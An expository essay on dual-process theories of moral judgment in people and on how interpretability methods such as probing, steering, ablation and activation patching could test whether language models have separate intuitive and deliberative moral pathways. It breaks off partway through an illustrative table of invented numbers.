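# Do Language Models Separate Intuitive and Deliberative Moral Processing Internally?

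## The two-process account of moral judgment and the tools for looking inside a language model

Psychologists have long argued that people reach moral verdicts through two kinds of process, a fast one based on feeling and a slow one based on explicit reasoning. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give moral verdicts, sometimes immediately and sometimes after several paragraphs of written reasoning. It is an open question whether these two kinds of verdict come from separate pathways inside the model. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings far more closely than a human brain's, and they can take both their hypotheses and their standard test cases from psychology.

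The two best-known cases involve a runaway trolley heading for five workers. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him to his death in its path. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set out both cases in this form in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), building on an earlier case by Philippa Foot in which the trolley's driver has to choose. Both actions would kill one person and save five. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, but everyone she asked about the footbridge case said the bystander may not push the man.

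Surveys show the same gap. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave both dilemmas to undergraduates at the University of Illinois, and 80% accepted diverting the trolley while 15% accepted pushing the man. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found a smaller gap among 70,000 visitors to a website, with average acceptance of 81% for the switch and 51% for the footbridge. Those visitors chose to take part, and roughly a third were young, college-educated men, so the 51% is a poor guide to the general public. It is still a reason not to treat "most people refuse to push" as a general rule. The ordering is much more reliable, since people in all 42 countries accepted the sacrifice more often in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

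### Greene's account

Joshua Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, attributes the gap to a conflict between two processes. The thought of shoving a man to his death triggers an automatic negative emotional response, which favours rejecting the act. Controlled reasoning about the number of lives saved favours pushing him. The emotional response is usually stronger in the footbridge case. Throwing a switch triggers a weaker emotional response, or none, so the judgment depends on the number of lives saved. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient.

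The two-process account claims that moral judgment involves two distinct processes and that each leans toward one kind of answer. The first claim could be true and the second false, since people might have a fast process and a slow one, each of which could produce either kind of answer. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, divides the second claim into the claim that automatic processing generates judgments against causing harm and the claim that controlled processing generates judgments for the greater good. He points out that evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. He also distinguishes "automatic" from "emotional". For example, a native speaker can recognize at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without feeling anything. Likewise, a language model could have a fast route to a verdict without having anything like an emotion.

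Intuitive processing means reaching a verdict quickly and without explicit reasoning, while deliberative processing means reaching it through explicit intermediate steps. A utilitarian response accepts a harmful act because it brings about the better overall outcome, and a deontological response rejects a harmful act even though it would bring about the better overall outcome. "Utilitarian" and "deontological" describe only the answer, since either process can lead to either answer. For example, someone can refuse to push after an hour's thought or say "push" without thinking.

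Greene concedes that, in principle, a single system could produce the same pattern of verdicts. In his early studies he classed a harm as "personal" if it had three features: it is serious bodily harm, it falls on a particular person or group, and it does not come from deflecting an existing threat. Suppose one system computes a score

S = a × (lives saved − lives lost) − b × (number of "personal" features)

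and approves whenever S is above zero. Both dilemmas have a net saving of four lives. The footbridge has all three features and the switch has only two, because throwing the switch deflects a threat that already exists. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, the switch scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the footbridge 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. The system approves of diverting the trolley, disapproves of pushing the man, and contains no conflict between processes whatsoever.

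Verdicts alone cannot settle the matter, so researchers who study human judgment have also examined response times, brain scans and patients whose brain damage changes their verdicts. If researchers have access to a language model's internal numbers, they can record every step of its computation and alter any part of it.

### How a language model produces an answer

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses the example prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which the model has to continue. "Justified" would be a utilitarian response in the sense above, and "wrong" would be a deontological one.

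Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For example, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state, and the sequence of hidden states at that token across layers is called the residual stream.

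Each layer changes the hidden state in two steps, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying these networks, write as plain addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + what the attention heads add + what the feed-forward neurons add

Attention heads move information between tokens. One head might bring information from "stealing" to the token "morally", and another might bring information from "child". Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in that token's hidden state and adds a vector scaled by the strength of its response. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can estimate how much a single head or neuron contributed to the result.

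Attention heads can use only the current token and earlier ones, so only the last token's hidden state can contain information from the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model turns that hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The next token is either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The run from prompt to next token is one forward pass. The score for "justified" minus the score for "wrong" is a convenient measure of the verdict because it can shift a lot before the output word changes.

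To write more than one token, the model adds each new token to the end of the text and runs another forward pass to produce the next one. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, works the same way, so 300 tokens of reasoning before an answer take 300 forward passes, all through the same layers with the same weights. Everything a later pass uses comes from the prompt and the text so far. Written reasoning gives the model many more steps of computation than a single pass allows, and it lets an intermediate result ("the child will die without it") serve as input to the next step.

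Many models now have a thinking mode, in which they write a chain of thought before answering, and an instant mode, in which they answer without one. An instant answer is the nearest counterpart to intuitive processing in people, and an answer after written reasoning is the nearest counterpart to deliberative processing. The parallel is loose because a single forward pass runs through dozens of layers, with many attention heads in each, and could contain two competing routes to a verdict or only one. A long chain of thought also does not guarantee that the reasoning in it affected the answer.

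### Four ways to look inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden state. For the medicine prompt, they might collect a few hundred sentences with the same structure, half about acts that break a rule and half about acts that do not, and record the hidden state at one layer for the last token of each. They fit the probe on most of the sentences and test it on the rest. If it sorts the new ones correctly, information about rule-breaking is present at that layer. This does not show that the model uses the information when it chooses between "justified" and "wrong", which is why Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of probing as weak. Depending on the sentences chosen, a probe that seems to detect rule-breaking may also be detecting only words such as "stealing" and "lying".

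Researchers build a steering vector by taking the average hidden state over texts that dwell on outcomes and subtracting the average over texts that dwell on rules. They then add the vector to the hidden state while the model processes the medicine prompt. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes steering vectors in general the same way, as differences between activations under contrasting conditions that shift behaviour when added back in. If the gap moves toward "justified", the vector has a causal effect on the verdict, but it is not necessarily the model's own representation of outcomes. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a great many directions in the hidden state make no difference to the output. Adding any of them to a working steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect, so infinitely many vectors would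 pass the same behavioural test.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what the model can no longer do. Researchers might set one attention head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and run the medicine prompt again. If the preference for "justified" collapses, the answer depended on that head. The head's role may not be specific to moral judgment, since a head that carries the word "child" forward will matter for any sentence about children.

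Removing a head can also understate its importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied true-or-false verdicts on factual statements and found that some later components counteract an earlier one even in the intact model, roughly in proportion to the strength of the earlier component's signal. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the gap in favour of "justified", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the gap falls by only 2 points, although the head itself contributed 3. Ahmad and colleagues add that zeroing and averaging remove different amounts of the signal, which makes results from the two methods hard to compare.

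Activation patching swaps activity between two prompts instead of deleting it. Changing one word of the example gives "Stealing medicine from a dying child is morally", which should push the answer firmly toward "wrong". The procedure, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains for non-specialists, takes three forward passes. The first runs the original prompt and stores every component's activity. The second runs the altered prompt. The third runs the altered prompt again, but replaces one component's activity with its stored activity from the first run. If the gap moves back toward "justified", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two cases.

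Patching gives stronger evidence about causes than probing does, but that evidence applies only to the chosen pair of prompts and measure of the answer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier work that a patching result shows that a component contributes under a particular setup, but does not fully explain how the model arrives at its answer. In the medicine pair, for example, both prompts contain the word "stealing", so a head that responds only to the theft does much the same thing in both runs. Patching it changes almost nothing, even if the model's verdict depends heavily on it.

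### Single and double dissociation

A component that affects moral verdicts could belong to a single process, so researchers need a comparison to argue for two. The classic comparison comes from the study of brain damage. The patient D.F. could not judge the orientation of a slot by sight, yet she could put a card through it when she treated the task as posting a letter. This is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. It suggests that judging orientation and guiding the hand rely on different mechanisms, but judging might simply be the harder task, which a single damaged visual system would fail at first.

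Other patients, with damage elsewhere in the brain, show the reverse pattern. They can describe the angle of the slot, but their hand misses it. These patients and D.F. form a double dissociation, in which two kinds of damage produce opposite patterns. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain this, because both kinds of patient would then do worse on the same task.

Ablation, which disables parts of a language model, is the counterpart of brain damage in people. Researchers might look for one set of components whose removal changes the model's instant verdicts but not its reasoned ones, and another set whose removal does the opposite. A different experiment would look for separate components that support deontological and utilitarian responses. Finding them would show that the model handles two kinds of moral consideration in different places, but it might still handle both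 in one quick pass.

### Why the answer matters

If a model has two routes to a moral verdict, they can produce different verdicts. A developer might test the model with short questions in instant mode, find its answers acceptable, and release it to users who mostly run it in thinking mode. Those users would seldom see the verdicts that the developer tested. A single shared route would make different verdicts less likely, though written reasoning could still change the answer by adding considerations absent from the first pass.

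A model's written reasoning may also not show how it reached its verdict. Kahane notes that a person's controlled reasoning can be extensive and still play no part in the verdict, if it only justifies an intuition that came first. The same could happen in a model if the first forward pass settled on "wrong" and the several paragraphs of argument that followed only justified that answer. A reviewer could then correct errors in the argument without changing the verdict, because the argument had not produced it.

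## What brain damage and imaging show about moral judgment in people

Greene's account started from brain scans, but its main support later came from patients with brain damage, whose verdicts are hard to explain without at least two separable influences on moral judgment. The scans are weaker evidence than they first seemed. The account's claim about speed has mostly failed in experiments that hurried or distracted people while they decided.

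### The first brain scans

In 2001 Greene and four colleagues gave volunteers "personal" moral dilemmas, such as the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, such as the switch, in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a rough measure of brain activity. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions the team linked to emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, while impersonal dilemmas produced more in regions the team linked to working memory. In the second of its two experiments, the team also timed the answers. Volunteers took longest when they called a personal harm appropriate, and the team attributed the delay to the effort of overriding an emotional response.

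These scans compared brain activity across kinds of story, not kinds of answer, as Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the whole two-process account. The scans therefore do not show whether brain activity differs between people who would push the man and people who would not. The stories also differ in more than personal force. In the set that later studies adapted from this work, one impersonal dilemma is about keeping the cash from a lost wallet, and one personal dilemma is about smothering a baby.

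Poorly designed dilemmas can explain the delay. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and removed the poorly designed dilemmas, in which few people endorsed the harm. The difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas then disappeared, according to Christensen and Gomila (2026) in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*. To see how such dilemmas could produce a delay, suppose that ten hard dilemmas split people evenly and take six seconds whichever way they answer, while everyone refuses ten easy ones in three seconds. A typical person accepts five harms, at six seconds each, and refuses fifteen, at an average of four seconds. Accepting therefore looks two seconds slower than refusing, although no single dilemma takes longer to accept than to refuse.

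In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2004) made a better comparison, between different answers to the same class of dilemma. In one dilemma, a person must decide whether to kill a crying baby to save many townspeople. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper side of the frontal lobes that helps with reasoning and self-control, was more active when volunteers accepted the harm than when they rejected it. Difficult dilemmas also activated the anterior cingulate cortex, which the team thought detects conflict.

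This is only half of the predicted pattern. Quinlan and Cohen note that the 2004 paper reports no matching rise in emotional regions when volunteers refused, and that one region with links to emotion was more active when they accepted. Inferring a mental process from an active region is also a general problem, because most regions are involved in several processes. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributes to many kinds of decision, and the anterior cingulate might be detecting errors rather than conflict. Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, themselves remark that the "moral brain" is at risk of including the entire brain. Scans of this kind are compatible with two processes, but also with a single process that is more active on harder problems.

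### Patients who accept more harm

Brain damage gives better evidence about causes. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The patients had largely normal intelligence and still knew the usual social and moral rules, but they had severe deficits in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and their bodily responses to disturbing pictures were abnormally weak. The team compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

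All three groups answered 50 scenarios: 18 non-moral, 11 impersonal and 21 personal. They did not differ reliably on the non-moral and impersonal ones. The researchers classed eight of the personal scenarios as "low-conflict", such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. In these, all six vmPFC patients and virtually everyone in the comparison groups refused. The other 13 were "high-conflict", such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. In each of these, a larger share of the vmPFC patients accepted the harm. Their odds of accepting were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients. An odds ratio of 4.7 would turn a 50% chance of accepting into about 82%. This is a large effect, but with only six patients the comparison with healthy people barely reached statistical significance.

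Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, questioned whether the extra acceptances were utilitarian responses. They had five moral philosophers classify the scenarios, and the philosophers counted only eight of the 13 high-conflict cases as clear choices between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option. Koenigs and colleagues then rescored their data with the philosophers' classification. On the 15 scenarios that offered a utilitarian option, the vmPFC patients chose it 71% of the time, compared with 51% for healthy people and 49% for the other patients. On nine scenarios that set self-interest against duty, the vmPFC patients accepted 6% of the harms, and the other two groups accepted 2% and 10%. The rescoring improved the finding by showing that the vmPFC patients differed from other people only when the harm served a larger benefit, and had not become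 indifferent to harm in general.

Ciaramelli and colleagues (2007) and Thomas and colleagues (2011) also reported that vmPFC patients accept such harms more often, as Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012) note in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*. Findings in dementia match this pattern only partly. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, reports a utilitarian bias in the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages social and emotional life. But it describes the deficit as especially pronounced in low-conflict scenarios, where the patients of Koenigs and colleagues answered like everyone else.

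In 2010, Moretto and colleagues measured emotional responses while patients were deciding, which Koenigs and colleagues had not done. They recorded skin conductance, which rises with the slight sweating that accompanies emotional arousal. Healthy people with stronger responses to the dilemmas were less willing to accept the harm, while vmPFC patients showed no such response before accepting it. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza had argued in 2007 that Koenigs's result contradicted Greene, because the damage included frontal tissue that Greene thought people need for utilitarian answers. Greene replied that a patient with no emotional response has nothing to override, so the missing tissue would not matter. Quinlan and Cohen treat that reply as an attempt to save the theory after the fact, and it was one when Greene made it. However, it implied that the patients' emotional response would be missing,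 and Moretto's measurements fit that.

*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, reports that vmPFC patients decide on these dilemmas faster than controls do. So a utilitarian response can be fast, and it can come from weaker aversion rather than more reasoning. This may also be true of people without brain damage. *Cold or calculating?*, an imaging study, links utilitarian answers of this kind to reduced activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex and less emotional aversion to harming.

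### What the damaged region does

Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative Moral Judgment*, proposed that the vmPFC combines emotional and practical considerations into one overall value. Volunteers in a scanner judged how upsetting each option was, how good its results were, or how acceptable it was overall. The vmPFC was most active when they judged overall acceptability. Greater activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps attach emotional value to things, went with fewer utilitarian answers, and greater vmPFC activity with more.

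This account does not easily explain the judgments of patients with vmPFC damage. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) argues that if the vmPFC only combines signals, damage to it should leave the amygdala's aversion free to affect the verdict directly, so patients should refuse more often. They refuse less often. Hu and Jiang suggest that the vmPFC helps to create the aversion by assessing the act against a moral principle, and can later weaken it in view of the circumstances. Their objection assumes that aversion can affect the verdict without passing through the vmPFC. If it can't, damage would block the aversion, but Shenhav and Greene would still have to explain how the number of lives affects the verdict.

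On either proposal, the two considerations come together in one region before the person answers. The practical side doesn't seem especially unemotional, either. In an earlier experiment that Heinzelmann and colleagues describe, Shenhav and Greene varied how many people an act might save and the probability of saving them. People whose moral ratings depended more on the expected number of lives saved also showed a stronger response to that number in the ventral striatum, a region that processes rewards.

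### Patients who accept less

Damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form memories and imagine scenes, may instead make them accept less harm. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave the same 50 scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain. The patients accepted 33.8% of the high-conflict harms, while 11 matched controls accepted 65.0%. The two groups did not differ on the other kinds of scenario. Afterwards, the patients explained their answers almost entirely by gut feeling. Most controls said they had felt the same revulsion, but had also pictured the scene and thought about the lives they could save.

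The patients had higher skin conductance than the controls for every kind of scenario, including one about harvesting turnips. The difference may reflect general arousal and not a response to harm, which would make it weaker evidence that emotion dominates their judgments. Their gut responses were also slow, taking about 36 seconds on high-conflict dilemmas. The controls took about 30 seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

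McCormick and colleagues contrast the 33.8% with a rate of 70.5% for the vmPFC patients of Koenigs and colleagues. The contrast is hard to interpret because McCormick's healthy controls, at 65.0%, accepted nearly as many harms as the vmPFC patients. Each patient group differed from its own controls, but the two control groups had different baseline rates. Results from other studies of hippocampal patients conflict with McCormick's, so the hippocampus is a poor basis for a theory. Craver and colleagues (2016) found no general abnormality, and a minority of their patients gave substantially more utilitarian answers than normal.

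Damage to the amygdala gives a more dramatic result. Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues tested five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic disorder that had damaged the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides but left the neighbouring central-medial part intact (*Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, 2022). They compared the patients with 11 healthy people from the same area, with similar IQ, religion and income. On dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, the patients' acceptance rate was 61 percentage points lower. In the standard trolley case, all 11 controls would throw the switch and none of the patients would. In a dilemma where a vaccine test kills one person and saves millions, ten controls accepted the test and none of the patients did.

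The patients understood that refusing would cost more lives. Four of the five explained that the sacrifice was too distressing or painful, and the fifth said only that her decision felt like the best one. They were about as reluctant to cause impersonal harms as personal ones, which is hard to explain if the emotional response depends on personal force. The study is small and its subjects come from a single community, but the patients' rates of accepting the sacrifice did not overlap with the controls'.

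### Is this a double dissociation?

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) makes people more accepting of harming one person to save several, and damage to the basolateral amygdala makes them less accepting. Both groups of patients answered the same kind of question, and their answers moved in opposite directions on a single scale. This differs from the double dissociation in vision, where patients did two different tasks, judging the angle of a slot and putting a card through it.

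A single process can produce that pattern, in which two kinds of damage have opposite effects. The one-score system described earlier multiplies the net number of lives saved by a weight a, subtracts b for each "personal" feature, and accepts the harm if the result is above zero. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, the switch case scored 1 and the footbridge case −0.5. If damage halves b, the scores become 2.5 and 1.75, and the system accepts both harms, as a vmPFC patient might. If damage halves a instead, the scores become −1 and −2.5, and the system rejects both, as the amygdala patients did.

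In the vaccine test, millions of lives are at stake, so a system with a = 0.5 would still accept the sacrifice. The patients' refusal therefore means either that the weight on lives had fallen almost to zero or that the aversion had become enormous. They answered the non-moral scenarios normally, including choices such as whether to harvest twenty bushels of turnips or ten, so they could compare outcomes in at least some settings where nobody had to die. But van Honk and colleagues had found in an earlier trust game that these patients invested twice as much in strangers as controls did, without expecting a fair return. That suggests a wider problem with using outcomes to guide choices.

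A double dissociation would require one task that depends on aversion to harm and another that depends on comparing outcomes. The vmPFC patients provide roughly half of the evidence, because they had weak emotional responses but could still compare outcomes. The amygdala patients would provide the other half if they had intact aversion to harm and clearly failed to compare outcomes even when nobody gets hurt. Their aversion is plausibly intact, but the evidence that they fail to compare outcomes is mixed. The lesion evidence supports two separable influences on moral judgment, but does not yet show two processes that each reach a judgment independently.

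### Load, deadlines and first answers

The lesion results don't test Greene's claim that one process is faster than the other. In 2008, Greene and colleagues tested it by having people search for digits on a screen while they answered moral dilemmas. The extra task should interfere with deliberation but not with intuition. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* recounts that the task slowed utilitarian answers, which accept the harm, and did not affect the speed of the others. But it did not reduce the share of utilitarian answers. This fits a deliberate process that needs more time under load, but the evidence would have been much stronger if the task had also led some people to reject the harm.

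Time limits have changed people's answers to moral dilemmas. Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that a time limit reduced utilitarian answers to high-conflict dilemmas but not to others. Cummins and Cummins worried that participants had used their reading time to decide, so they scrolled the text at a fixed speed. They gave some of their 189 students an average of 4.4 seconds to answer and let the rest take as long as they liked. The students with a deadline gave fewer utilitarian answers. In a second experiment, they reworded the question so that "no" was sometimes the utilitarian answer. The result held, so the deadline had not simply made people say "no".

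Other results from the same work went against Greene. Personal force and intention did not predict which dilemmas people found hard. People answered the footbridge dilemma in 3.1 seconds without a time limit, one of the quickest times, but took 7.1 seconds on a version of Sophie's choice, which involves no personal force. In a third experiment, some students rated pleasant photographs before deciding. They refused more often, although a pleasant feeling should reduce refusals if a negative feeling drives them.

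The strongest evidence against Greene's original claim comes from *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), in which Bago and De Neys asked people to answer under a deadline while doing a memory task, then to answer again after thinking for as long as they liked. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time, so deliberation can't be its usual source. Deadlines may still make some people more likely to reject the utilitarian option, as Cummins and Cummins found, but that is a much weaker claim than Greene's.

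Christensen and Gomila think response times measure how conflicted people are, whichever answer they choose. In their earlier experiment, people rated a redesigned set of dilemmas from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). They answered quickly when a dilemma's average rating was near either end of the scale and slowly when it was near the middle, whether the harm was personal or impersonal. These averages show that a clear "yes" can be as quick as a clear "no", but not how any one person decided. People still refused more often in the more arousing dilemmas, as Greene would expect, but emotion can also make people accept more often. Christensen and Gomila cite an experiment by Ugazio and colleagues (2012) in which disgust increased refusals and anger increased acceptance.

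### Greene's reply, and what it rests on

In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) gives up the claim about speed, granting that De Neys makes "a compelling case" against competing fast and slow processes in sacrificial dilemmas. He still thinks there are two separate processes and not just two intuitions. One process produces an emotional response and the other produces a rational response. His main evidence is the lesion studies.

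Quinlan and Cohen argue that researchers can infer how people reasoned from their answers only by assuming that people either reason about outcomes or follow rules, that each kind of reasoning always favours the same answer, and that neither produces errors. If half of a group say they would throw the switch in a trolley problem, half may have reasoned about outcomes while the other half followed a rule. But everyone may have reasoned about outcomes and half made an error, or everyone may have guessed. Quinlan and Cohen extend this criticism to process dissociation, a scoring method that estimates utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately.

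The second assumption is false, as the footbridge case shows. Suppose the man's body has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley. If the bystander pushes him, the expected number of deaths is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and if the bystander does nothing, it is 5. Someone who cares only about outcomes should refuse to push. Psychologists who score that refusal as "deontological" would be wrong to infer that a rule or a feeling caused it.

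The assumption about errors matters less for the lesion studies. Random guessing pulls answers toward 50%, but the vmPFC patients chose the utilitarian option 71% of the time, further from 50% than either comparison group. They also still refused nearly all the selfish harms. Quinlan and Cohen also call the two-process account unfalsifiable, which is too strong, since Greene withdrew his claim about speed after other researchers tested it. The charge is fairer for the account's claims about the brain, which have changed several times to fit whichever region turned out to be active.

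### Action values and outcome models

In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), Fiery Cushman proposed a way to distinguish the two processes that doesn't depend on speed, and van Honk and colleagues built their study on it. The distinction comes from research on how animals and machines learn from reward. The "model-free" process stores a value for each type of action, learned from past rewards and punishments, much like a habit. The "model-based" process uses a model of the world to predict what an action will cause, and values the action by its expected outcome.

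The stored value changes a little with each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward or punishment − old value)

Suppose a child gets a scolding worth −10 each time she pushes someone, and the learning rate is 0.5. Three scoldings lower the value of pushing from 0 to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. On the footbridge years later, pushing still feels bad, and equally bad whether it would save five people or five million. The outcome model doesn't use this history. It multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. If pushing is certain to work, the model gives pushing a higher value than not pushing, because one death is less bad than five.

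This version avoids several of the problems above. Comparing one death with five takes little effort, so an outcome model can immediately favour pushing, as many of Bago and De Neys's participants did. Both processes assign value, so neither has to be free of emotion. This version also gives a reason why people might refuse regardless of how many lives would be saved, as van Honk and colleagues found. In rodents, the basolateral amygdala supports choices that depend on outcomes, and the central-medial amygdala supports habitual ones. Damage to the basolateral amygdala should therefore leave the habitual process controlling choices.

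The human evidence for this is still indirect, because van Honk and colleagues inferred the missing outcome model from the patients' refusals. They did not, for example, teach the patients a new task, change what an action led to, and check whether their choices changed to match. The patients' own explanation, that the sacrifice hurts too much, fits an overactive aversion just as well as it fits a missing outcome model.

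### Which predictions survive

Four of the account's predictions are specific enough to test again, in new patients or in some other system that gives moral verdicts:

- **Weakening the aversion to harm should raise acceptance only where the harm brings a larger benefit.** Selfish harms should stay unacceptable. The vmPFC patients support this well. If selfish harms became acceptable too, the damage would have affected moral judgment as a whole.
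- **Weakening the influence of outcomes should produce refusals that stay fixed as the number of lives rises.** This rests mainly on the five amygdala patients. A stronger test would vary the number from two to millions in otherwise identical dilemmas, and would check separately that the subjects can still tell which outcome is better.
- **A stronger aversive response should go with more refusals.** Moretto's healthy subjects and Christensen and Gomila's arousal ratings both fit this. Both are correlations, and the photograph experiment is a warning that changing someone's mood need not change the verdict as expected.
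- **Interfering with deliberation should reduce utilitarian answers.** The evidence is split, because deadlines have reduced them in some experiments and the digit search only delayed them.

Utilitarian responses do not generally need deliberation, so a verdict that changes after more thought is not evidence of a switch from a deontological process to a utilitarian one. Personal force also does not reliably mark where emotion takes over. The patients with amygdala damage refused impersonal sacrifices too, and Christensen and Gomila found personal and impersonal dilemmas equally arousing. An experiment that compares only the footbridge and switch dilemmas therefore cannot show whether there are two processes or one.

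## What would count as two separate processes inside a language model

Magnetic pulses can briefly disrupt some regions near the surface of a person's brain, but researchers cannot completely switch off any region they choose, deep ones included, and then restore it. They can do this to any component of a language model, as often as they like, so in principle they could get further than the two separable influences that the evidence from patients supports. They first have to decide which result would count, because "this model has two moral processes" can mean at least four things:

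1. Researchers can decode two kinds of moral content from the model's hidden states.
2. Two directions in the hidden state change the model's verdicts in different ways.
3. Removing one set of components weakens one moral tendency and spares another, while removing a different set does the reverse.
4. The model's instant verdicts and its reasoned verdicts depend on different components.

Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before it, but only the claim about instant and reasoned verdicts concerns intuitive and deliberative processing. The others concern content, such as whether a model handles rules and outcomes separately, which it could do within a single forward pass. A model could also use different components for instant and reasoned verdicts while weighing rules and outcomes the same way in both. Evidence that a model separates rules from outcomes is therefore not evidence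 that it separates intuition from deliberation, or vice versa.

### What each method can show

Researchers test for decodable content with linear probes, and they find it easily. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, decoded the latitude and longitude of cities from the hidden states of all 17 models they tested. That is no reason to think a model has a separate process for geography. With moral prompts, a probe may also detect only the difference in wording between questions about rules and questions about outcomes.

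Steering tests whether a direction can change the model's verdict. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found one direction that tracked whether a question cited a rule or outcomes, and another that tracked whether the correct answer was permissive or prohibitive. Each direction hardly tracked the other's label, and adding either one to the hidden state shifted the model's answers. Shi calls this a double dissociation, but the term usually refers to abilities that patients lose, and Shi did not remove anything. A model can also respond to an added direction without normally relying on it.

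Only ablating a component, or replacing its activity with activity from another prompt, tests whether the model depends on it. To test the claim about opposite losses, researchers also need to measure two moral tendencies separately, since a single count of "yes" and "no" answers combines them. To test the claim about instant and reasoned verdicts, they have to repeat the ablations in both modes.

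### Process dissociation

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, someone who cares a lot about how many lives are saved and someone who hardly minds causing harm will both accept the harm. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) separated concern for the number of lives from reluctance to cause harm using process dissociation, a scoring method from memory research.

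The method uses two versions of each dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a driver who can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old lady. This version is incongruent because the number of lives favours swerving and aversion to harm favours staying on course. In the congruent version, a group of children stands where the old lady was, so both considerations favour staying on course. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives a congruent version of the crying baby dilemma in which the townspeople face hard labour instead of murder.

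The method assumes that a utilitarian tendency settles the answer with probability U. If it does not, a deontological tendency leads to rejection with probability D. If neither settles the answer, the person accepts the harm. This gives

P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the incongruent rate from the congruent rate leaves U, and dividing the incongruent rate by 1 − U gives D:

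U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

U therefore measures how much people's answers change when the outcomes change, and D measures how often people reject harm when the outcomes have not determined their answer. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered U but did not change D, while a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised D without changing U. Ludwig and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.10 between the two scores across 40 later studies.

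These results support two fairly independent tendencies, but they don't show that one is fast and the other slow. Ludwig and colleagues note that D seems to reflect an emotional aversion to harm in some studies and explicit thought about moral principles in others. So a high D doesn't indicate intuitive processing in a person or a language model.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers give a language model many dilemmas in both versions. They then remove one set of components, A, restore it, and remove another set, B. All the numbers in this table are invented.

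| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D | Utilitarian answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 40% |
| Set A removed | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 72% |
| Set B removed | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 19% |
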